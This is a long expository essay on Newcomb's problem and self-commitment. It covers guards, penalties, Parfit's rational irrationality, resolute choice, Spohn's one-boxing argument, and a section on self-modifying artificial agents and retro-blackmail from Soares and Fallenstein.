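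*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) reports Elster's definition of self-commitment and criticises it as too narrow. Under this definition, a person commits herself when she acts now so that she will later have only some of the options she would otherwise have had. Binding herself must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without help. But someone who goes to an evening lecture to avoid walking past a bar has bound himself, even though the lecture gives him some options he wouldn't have had on the street. How burdensome an act is also has no bearing on whether it binds the person.

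The two-boxer could copy Ulysses by hiring a guard and ordering him to let her carry only the opaque box out of the second room, whatever she says on the day. She does nothing irrational when she leaves with one box, because she has no other way to leave. She may well ask the guard for the second box. By CDT, it would be rational for her to ask, even though it was also rational to arrange on Monday for him to refuse.

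Her motive is stranger than that of Homer's Ulysses, who expected the song to overpower him. She expects to think clearly on Tuesday and has to guard against doing so. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound*, lists passion, changes of preference and time-inconsistency among the things people bind themselves against. Passion plays no part in her case, and her preferences don't change, since she wants money on both days. Time-inconsistency comes closest, because the best plan for her on Monday calls for an act that will not be best on Tuesday. Verbeek remarks of Elster's theory that rational people sometimes have to protect themselves against their own future rationality.

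### Attaching a penalty

People can also attach a penalty to an option without removing it. In Verbeek's retelling, Ulysses is an office worker on his way home to dinner with Penelope, and the Sirens is a bar full of his friends. In one technique that Verbeek takes from Elster, Ulysses leaves a large sum of money with a friend, who may keep it if Ulysses goes into the bar.

The two-boxer could sign an agreement on Monday to pay a friend $1,500 if she takes both boxes. Her payoffs, after any penalty, are then:

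| The predictor expected | If she takes one box | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $999,500 |
| Both boxes | $0 | −$500 |

Taking one box now leaves her $500 better off whatever the predictor did, so the dominance argument favours one box instead of two, and she can follow CDT throughout. She never pays the $1,500 penalty because she never takes both boxes. Any penalty above $1,000 would have the same effect, and at exactly $1,000 she would be indifferent.

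Her later choice isn't irrational. Her own reasoning now leads her to take one box, so she doesn't need a strong will and the inability objection doesn't apply to her. She also avoids the difficulty in the toxin puzzle, where the contract forbade this kind of incentive.

The plan is weak because the friend has a reason to cancel the agreement. Once the boxes are filled, he will get nothing if she takes only one. She could offer him $500 to tear up the agreement and then take both boxes, which would leave each of them $500 better off. A good predictor would foresee that bargain and leave the opaque box empty. She therefore needs to owe the penalty to somebody who would refuse to bargain, or to sign an agreement that nobody can cancel.

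### Changing one's character

Instead of relying on the guard or the penalty, the participant might change how she thinks, so that on Tuesday she is someone who leaves the thousand behind. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known argument that doing something like this can be rational, in a story he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

A man breaks into a house and hears the father of the family calling the police, who cannot get there in less than fifteen minutes. The robber orders the father to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting the children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. Handing over the gold would be irrational. The robber knows that the family could give the police the make and number of his car, so there is a great risk that he would kill them all before driving away. Ignoring the threat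 would also be irrational, because the robber might well kill one child to show that he meant it about the others.

Then the father remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling's book about threats and bargaining. He has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks a mouthful before the robber can stop him. It takes effect within seconds. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he seems unlikely to be able to write down the number of the car. The father may harm himself or his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

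Parfit concludes that, on any plausible theory of rationality, the father was rational to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still very irrational. He calls this **rational irrationality**. He is arguing against a principle that people sometimes rely on: if it is rational to give yourself a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. The father's madness meets both conditions while the robber is in the house, but his acts are still irrational.

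Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are rational on any view, because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with a version in which the robber sees the father take the drug and already knows what it does, so the father doesn't need to convince him of anything. The father still beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do only harm, even though they come from a state of mind that is saving his life, so it is hard to believe that they are rational.

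The revised story closely resembles the case of a two-boxer who takes a drug on Monday that will make her leave the thousand behind. The predictor responds to her state of mind at the examination, so when she later takes only one box, the act itself achieves nothing and costs her $1,000. Her case is even clearer than the father's in one respect, because he would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, whereas an antidote would be worth $1,000 to her once the predictor has filled the boxes. So her one-boxing would not be rational even on the principle that Parfit rejects.

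Whether she is irrational to leave the transparent box depends on what the drug does. If she still wants only money but the drug muddles her reasoning, she makes a mistake by the standard of CDT. If the drug makes her so averse to touching visible cash that she would pay $2,000 to avoid it, leaving the box is rational given her new preferences. On Monday, when she cares only about dollars, the two drugs are worth the same to her.

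Few people would bind themselves with a drug, but Parfit gives a more familiar example. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she believes this is worse for her and therefore irrational. But she does it freely and would not want to lose the desire, because without it her work would bore her and her life would go worse overall. Kate can say that her act is irrational but that she is not. A two-boxer could say the same about herself if, years earlier, she had cultivated a dislike of grabbing every last dollar because people with that trait tend to prosper.

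One might object that Kate can't be blamed for acts she can't avoid, given her desires. Parfit answers, in a way that resembles Gauthier's view of ability, that an act is impossible in the relevant sense only if she couldn't do it whatever her desires were, and Kate could stop work at six if she wanted to. But she can't both have the best desires and never act irrationally. The father is in the same position, since he would have been irrational not to take the drug and is irrational once he has taken it. So is the two-boxer on Monday, if her only way to bind herself is a drug that muddles her reasoning. Parfit doesn't think this is an objection to a theory of rationality, which can imply that a person in an awkward enough situation will do something irrational whatever she chooses.

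Gauthier would say that the later one-boxing is rational, since she is far better off than if she had never acquired the disposition. Parfit tests this idea with two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide anything from the other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave, and she protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Suppose this disposition has already saved her life, but he then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. By Gauthier's test she should refuse and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach, because she would have died sooner without the disposition.

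That seems absurd, and Parfit suggests that Gauthier should ask whether the disposition is doing her any good *at the time she acts on it*. This change would save her from the bomb, but it would remove Gauthier's support for one-boxing, because by the time the participant chooses, her disposition can do her no more good.

### Relying on resolve

A guard costs money and a drug is dangerous, so the two-boxer might prefer to resolve on Monday to take one box, and then do it. Meacham distinguishes two conceptions of binding, and whether this counts as binding depends on which one we use.

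On the first, people who can bind themselves have extra acts available. Picture a person's future as a tree, with a decision at each fork and an outcome at the tip of each branch. A complete strategy is a rule that picks one act in every decision she might face. At each fork, Meacham adds one binding act for every complete strategy, and this act takes her directly to the tip that she would have reached by following the strategy. Hiring the guard on Monday is roughly such an act. It skips the decision in the second room and gives her the same prospects as a person who takes one box there with both options open. (This is the assumption behind the figure of $900,000.)

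On the second conception, a person who can bind herself has extra willpower, so she always carries out the plan she makes. This ability adds no branches to the tree.

Meacham argues that willpower alone makes no difference for an agent who always follows standard decision theory (either CDT or EDT). If her plan agrees with the theory, she would have carried it out without any willpower. If her plan conflicts with the theory, she can't carry it out, because then she would not always be following the theory. A perfect follower of CDT who announces on Monday that she will take one box will still take both on Tuesday, however strong her will is.

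The conclusion follows almost directly from the description of the agent, so it doesn't show that strong-willed people can't do better. A person who usually follows CDT but keeps her resolutions can take one box, and if the predictor sees this in her, she will probably be rich. But she isn't following CDT when she leaves the thousand dollars behind.

Meacham himself raises a doubt about the second conception. If someone has an iron will, perhaps her decision on Monday is already an act that leads directly to the outcome, like hiring the guard. Scott Shapiro similarly holds that a genuine decision removes the other options. Verbeek objects that this would cure weakness of will, since anyone who sincerely decided to do the right thing would be unable to do anything else. We also could not criticise Ulysses for deciding to go home and then spending the night in the bar.

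In Verbeek's own account, Ulysses can still go into the bar, but his earlier decision not to makes it irrational. After work, he prefers dinner and a good night's sleep, but he expects to prefer beer when his friends call out to him. He also suspects that he will judge badly then, with his friends shouting and no time to think, so he has a reason to decide beforehand. A plan can help him only if he doesn't reconsider it whenever he feels like it. He should therefore reconsider only if he learns something new, and at the door he doesn't, because he expected both the invitation and the temptation.

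Some of this fits the two-boxer well. She too had a good reason to make her plan, and she learns nothing unexpected on Tuesday, since she knew on Monday that the boxes would be out of her control by the time she chose. Verbeek also allows that a plan can be rational for reasons that no longer hold when it is time to act, and the chance to influence the predictor could be such a reason.

But Ulysses sticks to his plan because he distrusts his later judgement, and the two-boxer has no reason to distrust hers, since she has paper, pencil and as much time as she likes. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark should not commit himself to avoiding girls for life, because he foresees a real change in what is good for him, rather than a mistake. The two-boxer seems closer to Mark. Planning to take one box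 makes sense while the plan can influence the predictor, but by Tuesday afternoon it no longer can.

There is also a general worry that Verbeek's account lets people create reasons just by deciding. He accepts that they sometimes do. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane, and she doesn't mind which of them gets it. She decides to flip a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. When it does, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, and it would have required the opposite if she had assigned the faces the other way round. So her decision created a reason. But that reason is one of fairness, and it settles a choice between outcomes she valued equally. The participant in Newcomb's problem cares only about money, and one of her options is $1,000 better than the other.

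Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolve more boldly. A *sophisticated* chooser adopts only plans that she predicts she will later want to carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even if she would choose differently when considering only what lies ahead. McClennen's argument is partly about cost. At R = 0.9, a sophisticated two-boxer could pay a guard $700,000 and still be better off, whereas a resolute chooser gets the same prospects without paying.

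That is a strong reason to want to be resolute on Monday. It is a weaker reason to leave $1,000 behind on Tuesday, because the father's madness was also very profitable, and few people would say that this made burning his manuscripts rational. McClennen also needs to claim that a person's standard of rational choice should be the one that does best over a whole sequence of decisions. A follower of CDT assesses each act by what it will cause from then on, so she would not accept that claim.

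### Whether binding answers the problem

While teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers relied on EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and many of them came to agree that they should also take one box when both boxes are transparent. Their argument is excellent advice for someone who can commit before the prediction is made, but Schwarz doubts that it bears on what to choose afterward.

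Schwarz thinks that a person who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton. When the time comes, she executes the plan blindly, without weighing what she knows and wants. So a rational agent who knew about the predictor in advance and could bind herself would end up with one box without deciding to take it. Schwarz thinks that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, and that this is consistent with the fact that a rational person might leave with only the opaque box.

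This describes the guarded participant very well, but not the one who would owe a $1,500 penalty for taking both boxes, since she can still take both and has a good reason not to. She rationally chooses one box, but she is no longer in Newcomb's problem, because the second box is no longer worth an extra $1,000 to her. The drugged participant may also make a choice of some kind. If she still wants only money, her choice is wrong by CDT, and if her desires have changed, the stakes are different for her too. Only the resolute participant faces the original problem with her desires and options intact, and a follower of CDT calls her choice a mistake.

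Binding oneself is a good way to get the million, and a two-boxer can recommend it without taking back anything she has said. It doesn't settle her disagreement with the one-boxer about what to choose when both boxes are within reach and the second still adds $1,000. Some philosophers have tried to settle that too, by having the agent deliberately take one box because people disposed to do so tend to prosper. Schwarz mentions Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as examples. An agent who followed one of these theories would not need a guard, and she would make a decision in the second room. But she would also have given up CDT, so the two-boxer on Monday can't become such an agent and still expect to approve of herself on Tuesday by her old standard.

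## Binding oneself when the prediction may already have been made

Suppose the participant learns the rules only on Tuesday, after the predictor has examined her and filled the boxes. A guard outside the second room offers to make sure she leaves with only the opaque box.

According to CDT, she should turn the guard down even if he works for free, because nothing he does can now put a million dollars in the box, and he would stop her from taking the visible thousand. She would even pay up to $1,000 to keep him away, although on Monday she would have paid up to $799,000 to hire him. Her wants and her theory of choice are the same on both days, but on Monday the guard could still have influenced the predictor.

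Followers of EDT need binding in the transparent version of the problem. For them, hiring the guard is still worthwhile after the predictor has filled the boxes, as long as they haven't looked inside, because hiring him is good evidence that the million is there. Under CDT, binding stops being worthwhile earlier, once the predictor has gathered its information.

Meacham describes a participant who can't influence the prediction however early in life she binds herself, because it was made before she was born. Following CDT, she takes both boxes and, if the predictor is nearly perfect, almost certainly gets $1,000. In Meacham's matching case for EDT, an agent has known what the boxes contain from the start of her mental life. She too takes both boxes and ends up poor. But if she has always known that the opaque box is empty, she has never expected taking it alone to make her rich. The follower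 of CDT, by contrast, agrees that people who take one box usually end up rich, but still sees no reason to take only one herself.

### Not knowing how late it is

A participant may not know whether the predictor has already examined her. Let q be the probability that the examination is still to come. At R = 0.9, binding herself costs her $1,000 either way, and adds $800,000 to her expected winnings if the examination is still to come. So binding is worth q × $800,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever q is above 1 in 800. At q = 0.01, it is worth $7,000. A follower of CDT should therefore bind herself unless she is almost certain that she is too late.

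*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) also makes the answer depend on the order of moves. It treats the problem as a game between an agent and a superior being, and measures the agent's confidence in the being by a probability she gives to the move order. If she cares only about her expected winnings, she takes one box when her confidence is above a threshold and both when it is below.

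A participant may also be unsure whether the prediction has been made if the predictor works by simulating her. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If a mind is whatever performs the right functions, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like hers. She would then not know whether she was the real participant or the simulation, whose choice decides what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box in this case if she cares about what the real participant wins. A chance of about one in a thousand that she is the simulation is enough, because one-boxing would add a million dollars to the box if she is the simulation and cost only a thousand if she is not. Neal allows that one might think this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. The argument doesn't apply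 to a participant whose predictor relies on ordinary statistics about people like her.

### Rewriting one's own decision rule

An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would not need a guard or a drug to bind itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find that an artificial agent that starts out with CDT would use this power to avoid only some of its losses in problems like Newcomb's.

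In a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if both follow causal decision theory (CDT), they defect and get 1 each.

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied. If it makes itself a cooperator, the copy will be one too, and each will get 2. CDT recommends this change because it causes the copy to cooperate. But suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another just after the copying. Its preferences haven't changed, but under CDT it can no longer influence the copy's choice, so becoming a cooperator would only lower its own payoff. The agent therefore keeps its rule, the copy reasons in the same way, and each gets 1.

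In general, CDT advises an agent to adopt the rule of always choosing whatever would have been best, judged by causal reasoning from the moment the agent adopts the rule. According to a reader's comment on the essay *can you control the past*, people call this rule "Son-of-CDT". An agent that follows it takes one box only if the predictor based its prediction on the agent after the change. If the prediction was based on the agent before the change, the agent takes both boxes, even if the predictor foresaw the change.

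Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Wednesday. One predictor scanned it on Tuesday and another will scan it on Thursday, and both are right nine times in ten. The agent will take both boxes from the Tuesday predictor and one from the Thursday predictor, so agents like it will average $101,000 in the first game and $900,000 in the second. If a third predictor makes its forecast on Friday but uses only the Tuesday scan, the agent will take both boxes from it too, because its choice depends on how old the predictor's information is, not on when the predictor makes the forecast.

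The commenter thinks this behaviour is hardly sane. A follower of CDT can reply that it is right, because nothing the agent does on Wednesday can change a scan made on Tuesday.

### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein think anyone who obtains an agent's original program can exploit the agent by putting it in a problem that began before the agent changed. They start with ordinary blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and able to predict the agent perfectly from its program, has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

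After the virus is released, an agent that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus. If the agent could commit to refusing before the researcher obtained its program, it would do so under CDT, because the researcher would see the commitment and not release the virus.

In **retro-blackmail**, the agent gets its chance slightly later:

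1. The researcher obtains the agent's original program.
2. The agent, which knows the situation, may install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original program whether the agent will have installed the patch, and releases the virus only if confident of being paid.
4. If the virus arrives, the agent pays unless it has the patch.

The agent's losses are then:

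| What the researcher predicts from the old program | The agent installs the patch | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| It will install the patch | $0 | $0 |
| It will not | $150 million | $100 million |

At step 2, the agent reasons much as a two-boxer does. The researcher is studying the old program, and nothing the agent does now can affect it. If the researcher predicts that the agent will install the patch, there will be no virus and the agent doesn't need the patch. If the researcher predicts that it won't, the virus is coming, and installing the patch would raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. So the agent refuses the patch. The researcher predicts the refusal and releases the virus, and the agent pays $100 million.

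Soares and Fallenstein add that if such an agent is certain that the researcher has predicted no patch, it would pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing one, since losing $149 million is still better than losing $150 million. They prefer to reason that the old program will reach the same conclusion as the agent, because it is the same program facing the same question. If the agent installs the patch, the researcher will have predicted that and will never release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

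This case is harder for CDT than Meacham's because the agent gets a free chance to bind itself before the researcher has decided anything, and declines it. Meacham's participant never gets such a chance in time. A follower of CDT can still say that the harm comes from the stolen program, since by the time the agent could act, it was in effect already dealing with someone who had predicted it.

The argument also depends on the agent being sure that it is not part of the researcher's calculation. If the researcher predicts by running the old program, Neal's point about simulations may apply. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated version or the real one, and cares what the real one loses. Installing the patch saves $100 million if the agent is simulated, and costs $50 million if it is real and the virus is on its way. CDT would then favour the patch. If the researcher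 studies the program without running it, the agent has no such reason to install the patch.

### Denying that it is too late

Some philosophers accept that nobody can influence the past but deny that the participant in the second room has missed her chance. The boldest defence of this view is Spohn's (2012) *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, which argues that CDT itself, properly applied, recommends one box. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but the complaint that the game rewards irrationality came to sound self-pitying to him.

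Spohn separates an act from the decision to do it. The decision can come much earlier, as when people go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning. It can also have effects of its own, because faces and gestures often reveal intentions. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a decision to drink the toxin, made before midnight, has two effects. The scanner detects it, which earns you the reward, and you drink the next day. The reward is worth far more than avoiding a few hours of sickness, so by CDT you should decide to drink. Spohn means a final decision, made without even the thought that you might reconsider.

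In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction are correlated although neither causes the other, so Spohn infers that they have a common cause. Ellery Eells had argued in 1982 that some background factor influences both the prediction and the participant's decision. But the participant knows her own beliefs and desires, and once she has taken them into account, her act gives her no further evidence about that factor. Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself is the common cause. If deciding on one box leads the predictor to put in the million, CDT should recommend that decision.

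Spohn compares two imaginary cases. In the first, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. If you have the desire, you may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking, so you would do better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second case, with the decision in place of the desire.

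One objection is that a participant who first hears the rules in front of the boxes hasn't decided anything before then. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, you have presumably long believed that there are no polar bears in the African wild, even if you have never asked yourself. He admits that it sounds strange to have decided something without ever having thought about it, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

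The comparison with a belief about polar bears in Africa does seem weak. Ordinary knowledge settles that belief without any deliberation, but nothing comparable settles a newcomer's view of Newcomb's problem. Spohn says that a rational person is committed to one box early enough just by being rational. Yet on his account one-boxing is rational because the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor, so he can't assume that rationality alone produced an early decision. And if a participant discovers that she was committed to both boxes, his argument gives her no way to improve her prospects, because she can't change what she was committed to earlier.

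Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, also thinks that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, but he doesn't think this helps a latecomer. He divides the problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has the information it will use. Before that moment, you can still influence whether the million goes in, and you should commit yourself to one-boxing. Afterwards, you should take both boxes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, adds that Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle both show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. This explains how his two pieces of advice fit together, but anyone who commits to one-boxing in the first stage will have to resist his advice to take both boxes in the second.

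### A decision as a golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to make Spohn's view less strange. They think a decision is a process that runs from the predictor's interview with the participant to her final choice, and that the common cause is the first stage of this process. They don't claim that she has already decided at the time of the interview. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices are consistent with one another over time. The predictor notices signs of how she thinks, and her way of thinking then leads to her choice.

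They compare this to a golf swing. Instructors tell players to follow through after hitting the ball, although the club can no longer affect it. The advice works because a player can't perform the first half of the swing properly unless the whole swing ends in a good follow-through. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason from dominance that, whether or not she has hit the ball well, she will spare her shoulder by stopping as soon as the ball has gone. If she plans her swing that way, she will hit one bad shot after another. Viger and colleagues think the two-boxer makes the same mistake.

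The golfer's plan spoils her shots by changing how she moves before she hits the ball. If she swung intending to follow through, and a wasp startled her into stopping just after she hit the ball, it would fly just as well. She has no time to make a new decision in the middle of a swing, but the participant can take as long as she likes.

Viger and colleagues accept that people may change their minds after the interview, perhaps several times, but argue that there are signs of these changes beforehand too. Someone might convince herself that she will take one box, infer that she must also have convinced the predictor, and then decide at the last minute to take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. They extend the argument to predictions made in the remote past, like the one in Meacham's case. They think that if a predictor could foresee before your birth that you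 would play this game at a particular time and place, it could also foresee the thoughts that lead to your choice without much more difficulty.

All this supports the claim that last-minute switching rarely pays, but not the claim that taking one box helps put the million there. Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice reveals what sort of person the chooser is and doesn't cause the money to be in the box. A follower of CDT can agree and still take both boxes.

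In one example from Viger and colleagues, a contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend plays for her. They agree with two-boxers that the friend should take both boxes, because nobody has predicted what she will do, but they think the contestant would have been right to take one. A two-boxer would find this odd, because the contestant and her friend face the same boxes, and the second box would be worth an extra $1,000 to either of them.

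In the other example, one box holds $1,000,000, but opening the box with the $1,000 sets off a trapdoor that drops the million out of reach 99% of the time. Viger and colleagues suspect that few two-boxers would be tempted by the $1,000, and that Newcomb's problem resembles this game more than two-boxers admit. But CDT also recommends leaving the $1,000 box shut here, because opening it *causes* the likely loss of the million. The expected payoff is $11,000 for opening it, compared with a certain $1,000,000 for leaving it shut. In the second room, taking the visible $1,000 doesn't remove anything from the opaque box.

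Neal replies to both Spohn and Viger and colleagues that their accounts conflict with common sense, since people can reconsider a view they held and reach a quite different conclusion. He means "free to reconsider" only in the ordinary sense, so the thinking may be fully determined and the predictor may often foresee where it will lead. He also rejects attempts to avoid the problem by cutting the thinking short. One writer proposed a predictor that would read a person's decision from electrical activity in the brain 350 to 400 milliseconds before she became aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

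His reply doesn't apply to a participant who made up her mind before the examination and is now just carrying out her plan, but it seems right for everyone else. If a participant spends an hour in the second room working through the arguments and they change her mind, that thinking helps produce her choice but cannot affect the boxes. The predictor may have foreseen the change, but she still made her decision after the examination.

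### Binding oneself before hearing of the problem

People who bind themselves to one-boxing before they have heard of any such problem are more likely to have done so before the prediction is made. The argument for doing this is that the disposition does them no harm before they face a predictor who rewards it, and then it probably makes them rich.

But the disposition does have a cost in Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's case of the demon who rewards people who would two-box in the original problem. Suppose that this demon and the original predictor are each right nine times in ten, and remember that everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. The average winnings are then:

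| | People who would one-box in Newcomb's problem | People who would two-box in it | Effect of the one-boxing disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $900,000 | $101,000 | +$799,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $101,000 | $901,000 | −$800,000 |

The two effects differ by $1,000 because the one-boxer leaves the visible thousand behind in Newcomb's problem, while nobody does in the Revenge. So the disposition pays only if Newcomb's problem is more than 800/799 times as likely as the Revenge. If you knew that you would face exactly one of them, the probability that it was Newcomb's problem would have to be above about 0.5003.

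The two demons' accuracy matters as much as how often they appear. If the Revenge demon were right only 70% of the time, the disposition would cost $400,000 in the Revenge instead of $800,000, and would be profitable overall as long as Newcomb's problem was at least about half as likely as the Revenge.

A reader asked Schwarz whether you could bind yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in the Revenge. Binding yourself this way doesn't help, because the demon in the Revenge bases your payoff on what you would do in Newcomb's problem, so whatever makes you win in Newcomb's problem will probably make you lose in the Revenge.

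Defenders of functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing, may complain that the Revenge is unfair. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than the original, since each demon gives a million dollars to people it believes have the disposition it favours. The original demon responds to what you will do in the game you are playing, whereas the Revenge demon responds to what you would do in a game you may never play. But both fix the money before you choose, and if you are deciding which disposition to acquire, you only need to know how often you will meet each demon.

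The reply to Schwarz that cases of trust are common and revengeful demons rare looks strong given these sums, because even a small difference in frequency is enough. Suppose a shopkeeper wants someone to run the till alone and offers a well-paid job to the applicant who strikes her as honest. She judges the applicants before any of them has a chance to steal. Whoever gets the job could later steal a little, but people who would do so are less likely to be hired, and no shopkeeper seems to prefer them.

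Schwarz's answer about integrity and reputation applies to many employees, though. An employee who would be ashamed to steal doesn't give up anything she would prefer to have when she leaves the till alone, unlike a one-boxer, who gives up the thousand. Such an employee can follow CDT and still be trustworthy.

That leaves a person who cares only about money, is sure she would never get caught and can't hide her character. For her, the shopkeeper's offer does have the structure of Newcomb's problem. But she has known all her life that people judge each other's character before trusting each other, so, like the participant on Monday, she has good reason to bind herself, in her case by becoming honest with shopkeepers. This would give her a reason to leave $1,000 behind for a predictor she has never heard of only if she couldn't acquire the habit of honesty without also acquiring the habit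 of leaving the money. Even then, if her chance of meeting such a predictor is one in a hundred million, and there are no revengeful demons, the habit of leaving the money is worth less than a cent to her.

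## Trying to do what the predictor does not expect

People who bind themselves to one-boxing become easier to predict, and the predictor rewards them for it. Others would rather be hard to predict. They hope the predictor will expect them to take only one box, so that they can take both and get $1,001,000, the largest sum in the game.

### Switching at the last second

The obvious way to try to surprise the predictor is to sincerely intend to take one box while it is watching, then take both at the last second. Soon after Martin Gardner described Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters. Some wrote that they would try this strategy if the predictor was still gathering information while they thought, hoping to change their minds at the last minute. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner published Nozick's reply that they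 gave the predictor too little credit.

The predictor forecasts the final act, so a good predictor will expect someone to take both boxes if she tends to abandon her intention to take only one when faced with the $1,000. If she already plans to switch, she doesn't sincerely intend to take one box, just as someone who plans not to drink Kavka's toxin doesn't intend to drink it.

The trick would have to work very often to be worth planning. At R = 0.9, people who simply take one box average $900,000. Let s be the probability that the predictor expects a switcher to take one box. Switchers then average s × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which exceeds $900,000 only if s is above 0.899. If the predictor is as accurate about switchers as about everyone else, s is 0.1 and they average $101,000, like other two-boxers.

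An accuracy of 0.9 doesn't by itself show that switching at the last second fails. Suppose 500 people have taken both boxes and the predictor foresaw this for 450 of them. The other 50 could be exactly the people who switched, in which case switching has worked every time. A switcher would need to know how the predictor did with people who tried it. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never, to her knowledge, been wrong, so if any of the people she knows about tried switching, it didn't work. Neal's version also rules out such an exception, because she must have no private reason to think the predictor is worse at predicting her than at predicting anyone else.

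Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, likens attempts to separate an early commitment from the later choice to a Somerset Maugham story. A servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad, borrows his master's horse and flees to Samarra. Death tells the master he was surprised to see the servant in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra. Death had foreseen the servant's escape, just as the predictor tries to foresee a switch after the commitment. If Death predicted with R = 0.9, he would go to the wrong town one time in ten, but the servant could not know when.

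Many of the one-boxers who wrote to the magazine thought that anyone who used the dominance argument was also trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this was too simple, since a convinced two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000.

### Second-guessing

Suppose the participant accepts that the predictor will have foreseen her switch. She might then think of switching back:

1. She plans to take one box. The predictor will have foreseen this and put in the million, so she may as well take both.
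2. She plans to take both. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty, so she had better be someone who takes one.
3. She plans to take one box again. The predictor will have foreseen this too, so she has the same reason as before to take both.

She can keep reversing her decision without finding a reason to stop. If she decides to stop after the seventh reversal because seven is her lucky number, the predictor may know that about her. She will eventually stop because she gets tired or has to go home, but her reasoning doesn't determine when.

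A reader commenting on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, was reminded of a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini has to pick the cup of wine that isn't poisoned, and he argues for one cup and then the other, based on what his opponent would expect him to think.

Unlike Vizzini, the participant changes her standard each time she changes her choice. She switches from one box to both because of the two-boxer's argument, then back because of the one-boxer's. A follower of CDT would settle on both boxes and a follower of EDT on one, and neither would need to guess how many reversals the predictor had foreseen. Only someone who mainly wants to prove the predictor wrong would keep switching forever while using a single standard.

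The cycle can settle down when many people play. Aaronson imagines predictors who get a slightly unreliable reading of whether each person is a one-boxer and want only to be right. If nearly everyone took one box, the predictors might stop checking and always put in the million, and people would then do better taking both boxes. As two-boxing spread, the predictors would start checking again. Aaronson leaves readers to work out where this ends.

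Suppose the readings are wrong 10% of the time and 50 people in 1,000 are two-boxers. Readings of "two-boxer" then come from 45 real two-boxers and 95 misread one-boxers, so the predictors are right more often if they ignore these readings and fill every box. If there are 200 two-boxers, such readings come from 180 two-boxers and only 80 one-boxers, so the predictors act on them and one-boxing pays better. With 100 two-boxers, or 10%, the same as the error rate, a reading of "two-boxer" is equally likely to be right or wrong. Below that level, contrariness does pay. But a predictor that fills every box is right about all the one-boxers and wrong about all the two-boxers, whereas the predictor in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem is equally accurate about both.

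### Deciding in a peculiar way

The participant might instead decide by a method so strange that nobody could follow it. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson imagines a participant who is annoyed with the predictor and remembers Andrew, a smug counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told him off for hiding candy bars. The participant counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" and gets 27. He takes only one box because 27 is an odd number and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do.

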